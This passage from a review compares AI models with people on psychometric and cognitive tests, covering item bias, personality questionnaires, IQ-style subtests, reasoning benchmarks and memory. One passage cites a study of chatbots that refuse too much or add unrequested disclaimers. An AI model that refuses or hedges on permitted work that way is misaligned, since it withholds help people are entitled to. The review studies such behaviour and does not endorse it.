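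*Checking Equity*, a tutorial on DIF, points out that two groups can have clearly different total scores without any biased items. If models are simply better at algebra than people, they should do better on all the algebra items, and that difference alone would not be DIF.

Suppose a researcher compares only the people and models who got 30 of the 40 items on a test right, and 90% of these people and 40% of these models solved a certain item. The odds of solving it are 9 to 1 for the people and 2 to 3 for the models. The natural logarithms of these odds are about 2.2 and −0.4, so the gap is 2.6. The Educational Testing Service, an American test maker, classes a gap of 0.69 or more as large in its guidelines. Researchers prefer log odds to percentages because a gap in percentages has to shrink as both groups approach 0% or 100%.

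The two groups have the same total, so the models must have done better than the people on some of the other 39 items. This item may be unfair to models, or several others may be unfair to people. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so someone has to look at the items to tell which is right.

A few such items can change a ranking. If a model solves 75% of ordinary items and a person solves 70%, the model wins a test of 40 ordinary items by 30 to 28 on average. Replacing three of them with items that the person has a 90% chance of solving and the model a 40% chance leaves the model slightly ahead, but replacing four puts the person ahead by 28.8 to 28.6. A larger lead takes more replacements to reverse. If the model solved 80% of ordinary items and the person 60%, it would take twelve.

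### Why a few dozen models are not enough

Studies of DIF in people use large samples. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) compared 1,016 students in South Africa with 4,750 in the United States on a 30-item physics test. An earlier study of the same test, *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), abandoned the analysis in two of its three samples because they contained too few women.

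If 40% of 30 unrelated models solve an item, the standard error of the log odds is about 0.37. A gap of 2.6 would almost certainly be statistically significant, but a gap of 0.69, still large by the usual guidelines, would reach significance less than half the time, even with a very large human sample.

Models are also related to one another. If the 30 come from six model lines, and models in the same line nearly always succeed and fail on the same items, the sample provides little more information than six models would. The chance of detecting the gap of 0.69 then falls to roughly one in eight, so finding no DIF in such a sample is very weak evidence that the test is invariant. False alarms are also a risk, because testing 40 items at the usual 5% level will flag two on average even when no item has DIF.

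Running each model many times produces more answers but not more models, which matters for the most relevant study of ability tests so far.

### Chemistry and quantitative reasoning

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) believe that *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* is the first study to apply DIF analysis to chatbots' test answers. They used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times, which produced 120 sets of answers per test.

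They matched chatbots and people on their scores on the other items, and then used two methods. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts test takers into bands by score and compares the groups within each band. The other method is logistic regression, which fits the equation

log odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

where "group" is 1 for chatbots and 0 for people. If β₂ isn't zero, one group has an advantage at the same score. If β₃ isn't zero, the advantage changes with the score, and can even switch from one group to the other.

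The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 exam items. Logistic regression with a minimum effect size flagged ten on each test. To check the methods, Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with random samples of people in place of the chatbots, so that any flagged item was a false alarm. The Mantel-Haenszel method produced scattered false alarms on both tests. Logistic regression produced none on the exam, and most of its false alarms in chemistry came from three items that were weakly related to the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend removing such items and then using logistic regression.

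The paper reports considerable disagreement between the two methods about who has the advantage. All 20 items flagged by logistic regression have the opposite direction in the Mantel-Haenszel results. This looks more like a labelling error than a disagreement, and the average chemistry scores fit the directions from logistic regression.

The check used random samples of people who were independent of each other, but the 120 sets of chatbot answers came from only six models. If a chatbot misreads a diagram in the same way on all 20 runs, the analysis counts 20 failures. A fairer check would have drawn six people and repeated each one's answers 20 times with small changes. It would probably have produced more false alarms, so some of the ten items flagged on each test may be false alarms too.

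Even so, some of the differences are too large to ignore. On one chemistry item, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were correct, a gap of 2.5 in log odds before any matching. On another, the chatbots led by 98% to 48%. Over the whole test, the chatbots averaged 76% and the students 71%. Without the three items where the chatbots led by the most, the students would be ahead, 75% to 73%. Without the ten flagged items, the chatbots would lead by more, 85% to 73%.

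Whether an evaluator should drop flagged items depends on what the test is meant to measure. Two chemistry experts found that the chatbots did badly on items with partial diagrams of particles and on one that required a long chain of calculations, but avoided some student misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms. The experts knew which group each item favoured before they explained why, so their explanations should be treated as hypotheses. If reading diagrams is part of chemistry, the diagram items belong in the test, and the chatbots are worse at that part of it. But including those items makes the chatbots' scores too low if the test is meant to measure only knowledge of chemistry.

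Scoring the two parts separately is often better than dropping either. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) did this with a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The number of items that functioned differently in OpenAI and Anthropic models fell from 13 with a single score to one with separate scores for standard requests, requests with context and requests for copyrighted text. Refusing isn't an ability in the sense used here, but the statistical point applies to ability tests, where DIF may be a sign that someone has combined two families into one.

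Neither of Zeinfeld's tests measures memory or theory of mind, so the chemistry result isn't evidence for or against comparing models and people on those families.

### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have studied invariance in models mostly with personality questionnaires, which don't test ability because their items have no right answers. These studies still show how a test can produce orderly scores for models without measuring what it measures in people.

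Dorner, Sühr and colleagues published one of the earliest such studies in 2023. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites it among the studies that found that models agreed with statements regardless of their content and that their answers did not group into the five personality traits found in people. The answers were still consistent enough to score high on the usual measure of reliability.

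Sühr and colleagues (2026) give the example of a questionnaire item that asks whether the test taker is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounts for about 36% of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%.

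The size of that difference is hard to interpret because the human loading comes from differences between people, while the model's loading comes from differences between repeated runs of one model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the small changes in their answers might not follow the five traits either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but they report that the questionnaire also failed when they created variation in other ways, such as telling the model to answer as different characters.

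Pairs of opposite statements are a more direct test. A person who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026) cites results showing that scores on statements worded in opposite directions correlate at −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but at +0.61 to +0.81 in language models. Habits of answering, such as agreeing with everything, account for 9% to 16% of the variation in people's answers and 81% to 90% in models'. Those model answers therefore seem unlikely to measure a trait.

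Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, studied whether a model can stand in for people when a test maker tries out a questionnaire. They had an open OpenAI model answer 14 questions about digital skills that 6,245 Korean adults had already answered. The model answered as 1,300 imaginary people of matching age, education, region and sex. Its answers were highly consistent, with a reliability of about 0.94, but it almost never chose the lowest answer, "not at all", which people chose in 14% to 22% of cases. Among people aged 60 and over with no more than primary education, 86% gave that answer to every question about computers, while none of the model's imaginary people did.

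High reliability therefore isn't evidence of invariance. A model can't get a good score on an ability test by agreeing with everything, but its answering habits can still affect its score. Sühr and colleagues cite a finding that changing the order of the answer options can lower models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### Invariance between models

Two models can also get the same score for different reasons. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had four recent models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire on behalf of people, given only demographic facts about them. Between any two of the models, 16 to 22 items had significantly different loadings. Because this is again a questionnaire, the result doesn't show that ability tests have the same problem.

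Sühr and colleagues argue that they probably do, because developers train models on different material. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gained 10 percentage points in law and lost 50 in chemistry would answer about 176 more law questions correctly and 152 fewer chemistry questions. Its overall score would rise, though few readers would call that an increase in general intelligence.

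Complete invariance may be too strict a requirement. *GYROval* notes that researchers who compare cultures disagree about whether they need it, and that the index of human values it builds on doesn't meet it across countries. A more realistic aim is to find the items that function differently in models and people, then check whether the conclusion holds when those items are removed or scored separately. If a model outscores most adults with and without the doubtful items, the doubts don't matter much.

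### Altered questions

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis requires many test takers. An evaluator with only one model can instead change the questions in ways that don't alter the ability being tested, such as using new names and numbers, rewording the questions, or reordering the answer options. If the score falls a lot, the original score depended on something besides that ability.

People have to take the altered version of the test too, because the evidence comes from comparing their drop in score with the model's. Suppose a model falls from 85% to 65% on reworded reasoning problems. If people fall from 80% to 78%, the new wording has exposed a weakness specific to the model. If they fall from 80% to 60%, it has simply made the problems harder.

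*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) made this comparison with reworded personality questions. People's results hardly changed, with agreement between versions of 0.88 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. All four models were generally less consistent. The algebra problems set in both words and pictures are a good example of the method for ability tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on both versions, so its score is much easier to interpret as a measure of algebra ability than that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did much worse with pictures.

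### Leaked questions

When a model has seen some of the questions during training, invariance fails because the intercept is higher for those items. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that leaked questions may explain some of the newer chatbots' very high scores.

Human results help to detect whether leaked questions have inflated a model's score. An evaluator can write new questions, keep them private, and choose a set on which people score the same as on the public ones, say 60%. If the model scores 90% on the public questions and 62% on the private ones, the public score is probably inflated. Without the human results, nobody could tell whether the new questions were just harder. If the model scores 90% on both, leaks of the public questions can't explain its score, although it may still have practised many similar ones.

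### Patterns of mistakes

Two test takers who both score 70% may miss different questions. If a test measures the same ability in models and people, the questions people find hard should usually be hard for models too.

The evidence is mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which the order of question difficulty for GPT-3.5 correlated at 0.87 with the order for people. But the estimated difficulties were far off, with a typical error of 1.9 on a scale where the questions ranged from −2 to 2. So questions can have a similar order of difficulty for a model and for people even when the whole set is far easier or harder for the model.

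Zhou, Liu and colleagues used 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 middle-school pupils had answered, and told models to predict a typical pupil's answers. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with its reasoning mode on, the order of difficulty in the predicted answers correlated at only 0.24 with the order for the real pupils. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the prompt described which of five skills an imaginary pupil had mastered, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills also matched that of the real pupils.

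Neither result quite tests the model's own ability, because the model was imitating a pupil both times. The 0.24 may also be due to a shortage of mistakes, since a model that gets nearly everything right gives little evidence of which problems it finds hard. The higher figures show that the model can imitate gaps in knowledge when asked. To compare difficulty fairly, an evaluator needs problems that the model gets wrong about as often as the people do, even when it is doing its best.

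Differences in the pattern of mistakes can also be useful. Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, proposed a way to detect students who copy answers to multiple-choice tests from AI. This can work only if AI answers differ from what item response theory predicts for people. The same lack of invariance makes it difficult to compare AI with people.

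Similar mistakes are limited evidence that a test measures the same ability in models and people, because a model may have read thousands of wrong answers by students and learned to repeat them. A model that makes different mistakes from people may still have the ability, since the mistakes may come from how it receives the question. For example, a model may make spelling mistakes because it receives text as tokens, which often contain several letters.

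### Tests made for AI

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop tests specifically for AI and stop treating human tests as measurements of it. Such tests would start from the ways models differ from one another, some of which may have no human counterpart. Researchers could also check these tests more thoroughly than any human test, because they can change a model's training data or the text it sees, start every session afresh, and make the test as long as they like.

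Sühr and colleagues adopt a definition under which a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. Evaluators could check for this causal link in models with experiments that psychologists can't run on people, such as temporarily removing part of the memory. Suppose an evaluator gradually removes older messages from a model's context. Its score on a test of remembering the conversation should fall, and its vocabulary score should stay the same. If both fall by the same amount, the memory test isn't measuring memory in particular.

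Sühr and colleagues list difficulties with their own proposal. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a population, but it is unclear what the population of models is when so many are adaptations of a few originals. Researchers also disagree about whether to count a model as one individual or as a whole population of possible answers. New models may also arrive so quickly that a test is out of date soon after it is calibrated.

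A test designed for AI isn't necessarily valid either. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of chatbots, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers formed five reliable factors, which were similar in each half of the data. He then collected 2,500 samples of the models' actual behaviour and had 151 people rate a subset. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average. The correlation was 0.40 for wordiness, a partial exception, and −0.14 for caution about requests.

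Contreras estimates that the ratings, though imperfect, could have supported correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so their flaws are too small to explain this result. More likely, a model's description of itself has little to do with what it does. An ability test has an advantage because it samples performance instead of relying on the model's description of itself, but it too can be reliable and fail to predict anything outside the test.

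A test that measures something only models have can't have a human baseline. Tests made for AI are a good way to compare two models, but comparing models with people requires tasks that both can do, and those tasks must be checked for invariance.

### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives a philosophical reason to expect these checks to fail. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and a system can be good with some and bad with others. Putting all systems on one scale would require listing the kinds of task and giving each a weight. The paper argues that any such list is arbitrary, and that equally reasonable formulas could give the same system quite different scores.

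They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". The terms describe how similar each is to us and don't rank one above the other. They expect AI to combine abilities in ways that people rarely do, with superhuman results beside mistakes that hardly any person would make, because its design and history differ from ours.

In people, doing well on an IQ test may go along with a wider set of abilities. A model can learn to solve the same puzzles without acquiring those other abilities, so its high score isn't evidence that it has them.

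The argument also applies to some criticism of AI. Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after a change that no person would notice, and critics have taken this as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They think a ridiculous mistake or a brilliant score on one kind of task shows little about a system's other abilities.

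The objection to a single scale seems right, but a composite score can be arbitrary and still be useful for a stated purpose, such as tracking the overall pace of progress. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. Models' scores on text benchmarks correlate strongly, so success on one is a fairly good sign of success on the others. The case for strangeness is stronger for abilities outside those benchmarks, such as handling objects or negotiating for a week, where there are few scores to correlate.

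### Prediction without a shared mechanism

Someone who uses tests to choose a model can reply that a test doesn't need to measure the same ability in models and people if it predicts useful performance. An accountant can rely on a calculator even though it doesn't do sums as people do. If models that score higher on a reasoning test also make fewer mistakes in contracts, a law firm can use the test to choose a model without knowing what the test measures.

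Some evidence supports a modest version of this reply. Ruan and colleagues used benchmark results to predict the scores of models released later. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are good for ranking models, and cite studies in which researchers rebuilt two well-known image tests from scratch. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same.

The reply works less well for comparisons with people. Sühr and colleagues point to evidence that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, and no model shares its training data with a person. An employer knows roughly what to expect from a human buyer who does well on a theory-of-mind test. The AI model that negotiates with the parts supplier may do equally well on the test and still give way whenever the supplier pushes. The employer could use the test to predict correctly which of two models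 will get the better price, and still be badly wrong about whether either will match the human buyer.

A study could check this by giving the theory-of-mind test to, say, 100 buyers and as many unrelated models as possible, then having them all negotiate with the same suppliers. The researchers would plot price against test score for each group. If both groups fall along the same line, a given score predicts the same price for a model as for a person, which is all the manufacturer needs. If the lines have the same slope but different heights, the test can rank models, but the manufacturer needs to correct for the difference before comparing models with buyers. If the line for models is flat, the test is useless for choosing a negotiator, even if the models' answers look human.

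Someone who claims only that the test is useful has to make such predictions in advance for models from new model lines, and show that they are more accurate than predictions from size and release date. For the stronger claim that models have the same ability as people, the items should also function alike in both groups, the scores should hold up on reworded and new questions, and experiments that weaken the ability should lower the scores that depend on it without changing the others.

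Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view needs evidence too, because examples of odd mistakes don't show how unusual AI is. The best evidence would be that, among models and people with equal scores on a human test, the models' other abilities vary much more than the people's. If those abilities vary about equally, the score is nearly as informative about a model as about a person, and the models' intelligence is less strange than Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect.

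## What the record shows for each family

Evaluators have tested some capability families far more thoroughly than others. There are many scores for reasoning on hard tests, but hardly anyone has measured whether a model remembers last week's conversation or can deal with the same person over several days. Human scores are even scarcer. The best comparison with human norms covers models from 2024, and many of the strongest results since then have no human score for comparison.

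### The Wechsler test of 2024

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues described their ten models as exceptional with words and strings and very poor with pictures. Most models scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension, at or above the 99.5th on working memory, and no higher than the 10th on perceptual reasoning. This description fits the large models well, but Gemini 1.5 Flash reached only the 82nd percentile on verbal comprehension, and Gemini Nano, which is small enough to run on a device instead of in a data centre, only the 23rd.

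Nano's abilities were unusually uneven even within these two families. It answered general-knowledge questions better than 99.9% of people, but was in the bottom 0.1% at explaining what two things have in common. It could repeat nine digits in order but only three in reverse, and about 98% of people in their late twenties can reverse three.

The working-memory percentiles need careful interpretation because the test has a ceiling. Its longest list has nine digits, which 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 can repeat. About 7% of them can reverse eight digits, the longest list in that part of the test. A perfect score doesn't show whether a model would fail at ten digits or at ten thousand.

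On the visual tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 10th percentile, while the other five models scored in the bottom 1%. Sonnet matched the average person on the weight-balancing puzzle and reached the 25th percentile at completing patterns. Its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, was in the bottom 0.1% on both. Neither model could identify what was missing from a picture, so even in 2024 "perceptual reasoning" included some abilities that were improving and others that were not.

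Models from about the same time did better at visual reasoning in another study. PsyPost reports that the best models had an estimated IQ of roughly 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones, the latter slightly above the human average, although they failed several of the visual sections completely. The two studies used different questions, but models did better on text than on visual questions in both. Of the two studies, only the one using the Wechsler test found that models were in the bottom 1% of people at visual reasoning.

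### Six Gemini models on the AIQ Benchmark

The 2026 follow-up has no Wechsler scores for newer models. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues instead wrote nine new subtests, with 428 questions in total, and called them the AIQ Benchmark. They wanted questions that went well beyond human limits, so the lists in the memory subtests have between 2 and 1,600 items. Six Gemini models took all nine subtests, with these percentages of correct answers:

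| Subtest | Flash 1.5 | Pro 1.5 | Flash 2.5 | Pro 2.5 | Flash 3.0 | Pro 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96 | 97 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Algebra in words | 46 | 62 | 87 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| Matching a list of digits | 67 | 72 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a list | 39 | 56 | 67 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting digits | 61 | 72 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting digits and letters | 50 | 78 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
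| Completing patterns | 29 | 36 | 53 | 62 | 84 | 80 |
| Algebra in pictures | 31 | 28 | 69 | 69 | 92 | 97 |
| Finding what is missing | 53 | 55 | 53 | 63 | 69 | 80 |

The vocabulary subtest barely tests these models. Its 184 words range from common to very rare, but the models did about as well on the rare ones as on the common ones. The four memory subtests stopped being informative once Gemini 3.0 Flash got every item right. Only the picture subtests still leave room for improvement.

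Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models' ability to make sense of a scene "remained largely stagnant" and that their reasoning depends on language. Both claims fit the first four models better than the last two. Gemini 2.5 Pro found what was missing in 31 of 49 pictures, only a few more than 1.5 Flash's 26, but 3.1 Pro got 39. On the algebra problems, 3.1 Pro did equally well whether they were presented in words or in pictures. The scores are imprecise because there were so few questions. For example, the uncertainty range for 3.1 Pro's score on the missing-object pictures is 65% to 90%.

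The six models alternate between smaller (Flash) and larger (Pro) ones and come from only four numbered versions, although the paper describes them as generations. Differences between neighbouring columns can therefore come from size as much as from newer training. Comparing only the Pro models is safer, and gives 36%, 62% and 80% for completing patterns.

Across all nine subtests, 3.1 Pro's estimated odds of a correct answer are about 52 times those of 1.5 Flash. On a question that 1.5 Flash had a 50% chance of answering correctly, 3.1 Pro would have a 98% chance. The estimate allows for differences in difficulty between subtests, but it assumes that each model's advantage, in log odds, is the same on all of them. It therefore can't show whether the models improved more in one family than in another, so the evidence for that has to come from the table.

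It is also hard to tell how good 80% is without human scores. The researchers made the missing-object pictures by erasing something important from AI-generated images. These images may have other oddities, and people might disagree with the official answer on some images. If a sample of adults also scored 80%, there would be no visual weakness to explain.

### Three clinical tests with a few human scores

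NeuroCognition has human scores, though from very few people. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on patients and healthy adults. In the first, Raven's matrices, the test taker sees a grid of nine cells and works out what belongs in the empty one. The cells contain shapes in the picture version and strings of characters in the text version. The strings follow a rule, such as the number of vowels rising from cell to cell.

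In the second test, the test taker searches for tokens hidden in boxes. Once found, a token moves to a box that has not held it before, so a good player never reopens a box that can't contain a token. The score is the share of tokens found, with a penalty for pointless moves. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token. The third test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning.

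Ten models took the tests. Their results depended heavily on whether the task came as text or as pictures, as two of them illustrate:

| Test | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices, text (multiple choice) | 43% | 54% | 56% |
| Raven's matrices, pictures | 81% | 28% | 22% |
| Box search, hard version, text | 97% | 100% | 87% |
| Box search, hard version, pictures | 96% | 63% | 0.5% |

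The strings were harder than the shapes for people, but the reverse was true for models. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored highest of the models on the picture matrices, with 49%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 40%. Guessing would give 12.5%.

Memory failures don't explain most of the very low scores on the box search. On the hard picture version, Claude Sonnet 4 used all 144 guesses. On average, 83 of them named boxes that didn't exist, and 44 couldn't be read as answers. The model evidently couldn't read positions off the grid, so the test didn't measure how well it could keep track of the tokens.

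GPT-5's errors are more mixed. About a third named boxes that didn't exist, and the rest were pointless searches of real ones. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember what they have done, while models struggle to use information they already have. The claim about people is well supported, because they improved from 90% to 98% overall when they could see their earlier moves. The claim about models is doubtful for GPT-5, because it scored 99% when the picture came with a text description and it didn't have to read the information from the image.

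Models did best on card sorting, where more of them reached the human range. People averaged 84% when they could see their earlier attempts. In the picture version, the weaker models made most of their mistakes after they had found the right rule. They either drifted away from it or went back to one that the feedback had shown to be wrong.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also had difficulty with roughly the same versions of the tests as people did. Their rank correlations with people were 0.72 and 0.79, compared with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two people. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was near zero or negative. This is some evidence that the tests work similarly in people and in the two leading models, but not in the rest.

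The human data are weak. Eleven young adults did the box search and card sorting, and nine did the text matrices, with 15 questions in each format. The 81% for the picture matrices comes from an earlier study with other participants. Model scores also varied a lot between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 41% over three attempts at the easy picture search, with a standard deviation of 38 points. A better study would probably still find the large gaps, such as 81% against 49%, but might not find the small ones.

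### Reasoning

ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark of coloured grids, has the clearest series of scores for reasoning on unfamiliar problems:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best models | about 3% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 9.9% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini Deep Think | 85% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95% |

OpenAI reported the last figure itself, in *GPT-6 Astra*. The average participant in ARC Prize's human study scored about 60%, so the best systems passed that level between late 2025 and early 2026.

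The series mixes systems with very different budgets. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) announced that the best entry in its public competition had scored 24% on a separate private set of puzzles, at a cost of $0.20 per task. That score is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, but it came from a cheap specialised system, so the two don't belong on one curve.

A score of 95% shows that a model can work out this kind of rule more reliably than most paid participants. How far the skill extends is less clear. Developers had known the format for well over a year before the latest results and could have trained on similar puzzles. A Google system had already reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games in March 2026, but the best frontier model scored 0.5% on the new test. The harness, rather than weak reasoning, caused some of that drop.

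The games also require more kinds of reasoning than the grids. ARC Prize lists exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal without being told one, and planning. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted by OpenAI, said Astra beat the human standard for efficient play on 96% of the levels and called this effectively human-level. The 96% probably comes from the Provider Adapter harness, not the standard one.

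The hardest widely used mathematics test is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, when the tier had 50 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%. It later solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

These two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The smaller set can't explain much of the rise. A score of 5% on the old set means two or three correct answers, and three out of 43 would still be only 7%. Corrected answer keys could matter more, since some early answers marked wrong may have been right. But dozens of correct answers would have to have been marked wrong to account for most of a 90-point increase, which seems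 very unlikely.

Tier 4 seems to have no human score. An ordinary adult would get close to zero, and a professional mathematician would probably do well only on problems near their own speciality, so a percentile would mean little. Open problems allow a better comparison, because mathematicians have already tried and failed to solve them. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's simple games with the standard harness.

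### Memory

Recall within a single input and memory across sessions are different abilities, and nearly all the results are for the first. In the AIQ memory subtests, the newest Gemini models made no mistakes with lists of up to 1,600 items, while most people can't hold more than nine digits. But the list stays in the model's input while it answers, as in the typed version of Digit Span, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

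A list of 1,600 digits is also short compared with the documents people give to models. Haznitrama and colleagues ran a more demanding test in which they split a question and its source passages into single words and sent each word as a separate message. The model replied "Okay" to each message until the end, when it had to answer the question. The strongest models could find facts scattered over this very long conversation, with GPT-5 scoring 94% and Gemini 3 Pro 93%. Weaker models from the same period did much worse, with Grok 4 Fast scoring 46% and the open model GLM-4.5V 27%. No people took this test.

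Memory across sessions is the ability to learn something in one conversation and use it in a later one without being given the old transcript. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero points for this ability in 2025. Newer products may do better, but there seem to be no published scores from a 2026 test to show how much.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most benchmarks to testing memory, because a player has to remember what happened many moves ago. OpenAI reports that no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once the harness stopped discarding its reasoning, but this doesn't show whether the system would remember anything about the game a week later.

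A proper test could tell a system 50 facts during ordinary work on Monday, correct ten of them on Tuesday, and check on Friday which versions it uses. Some questions should require it to act on a fact without a reminder, as a buyer does when remembering a supplier's discount. People could take the same test, with and without notes. The results would also have to separate the model from the product, since a chatbot that saves notes about its user may pass while the same model without that feature fails.

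### Learning, attention, metacognition and executive functions

In March 2026, Google DeepMind offered $200,000 through Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues named these five as the abilities on the company's list with the worst shortage of tests. Entries closed on 16 April, and the results were due on 1 June. The competition could expand what evaluators can measure, but it was not meant to produce an official profile of any model, and none seems to have followed.

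In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon reports that their benchmark, Turn Bench, won a prize for executive functions. It has two sets of simple games. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. In the battle games, the player must find out which of three creatures does well against which opponents, and in some versions the strengths reverse partway through.

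The failures look much like failures of executive function in people. In one farm game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this a critical mistake, but decided it had to finish what it had started and kept building. In a battle game, the open model Qwen3-30B found the ideal match on its third turn but kept testing alternatives until about turn 13. By then the strengths were about to reverse, and it failed to adapt.

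All five human testers found the battle games trivial. Five people are too few for a baseline, although if the games are trivial, a larger sample would not change the result much. A more serious problem is that, to save money, Turn Bench counts a farm game as won as soon as the model makes the right change of strategy. It therefore measures whether a model changes its plan, but not whether it carries out the new one. zxsimon says models nearly always did, but carrying out a plan is also an executive function.

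zxsimon also doubts that the scores would carry over to practical work, and accepts that Turn Bench neither resembles real use nor shows that its results hold up under different prompts. There is also no way to be sure that a model was trying. The examples in the article involve small models, so they are weak evidence about the best ones. For those, card sorting in NeuroCognition is the better result, since it has human scores and several models reached them.

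Metacognition is harder to test because a model can learn to sound sure or unsure without acting accordingly. zxsimon proposed measuring it by having the model bet. Suppose a correct answer wins $1, a wrong answer loses $3, and the model may decline to answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − 3(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. A model that answers has shown at least 75% confidence, regardless of how sure it sounds. By varying the stakes, the evaluator can estimate the model's confidence on each question and compare it with how often the model is right.

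This works only if the model maximizes its expected winnings regardless of risk, which is doubtful for both models and people. It is still a better design than asking a model to state its confidence. The proposal includes no scores for current models or people on such a test.

The tests of attention and learning are also limited. The AIQ subtest called "numeric attention" requires copying a list exactly, which tests careful reading more than the ability to ignore distractions. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to learn the rules of a game, which Astra does very well, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether the learning lasts. Good tests of either family would also need a human baseline.

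### Social ability

The Wechsler test has one subtest of social judgement, in which the test taker explains how to handle everyday situations and why certain customs exist. Nine of the ten models in the 2024 study scored at or above the 99th percentile on it, and Gemini Nano reached the 75th. These are the study's only results for social ability with proper human norms. They measure knowledge of what people ought to do, which a model can get from reading, and are weak evidence of how it would behave in those situations.

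The main difficulty with theory of mind is the quality of the tests. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they examined don't require theory of mind, and Ying and colleagues found that, in the benchmarks they checked, people often disagree with the answer keys. A high score is therefore hard to interpret. No 2026 test with a solid human baseline seems to have replaced these benchmarks.

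Persuasion has the best human comparison. The June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Experts are a much tougher comparison group than paid volunteers on a website, and a donation is better evidence of persuasion than a participant's statement that an argument was convincing.

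This doesn't settle whether models have good social ability in general. A speaker can persuade by understanding the listener, but also by using knowledge and language to produce more facts and arguments than the listener can answer. An evaluator could distinguish these methods by withholding all information about the listener from the system and measuring how much less persuasive it becomes.

Persuading someone to donate has a clear goal and ends with one decision. Negotiating with a supplier for a week requires a model to hold its position, notice when the other side's interests change, and maintain a working relationship that both sides want to continue. A model that is excellent at persuasion might still be poor at resisting it. The nearest standard benchmark to such a negotiation is τ-bench, which uses simulated customers. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of current models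 and experienced people over several days of dealing with the same human partners.

### Vision, space and robots

Tests of visual and spatial reasoning are sometimes grouped with physical ability, but a system can pass them without controlling anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads diagrams of balanced scales almost perfectly, whereas models from 2025 did far worse than people on Raven's matrices shown as images. The later Gemini scores come from a different pattern test with no human baseline, so they don't show whether the gap has closed. The NeuroCognition tests are public, so this would be easy to check.

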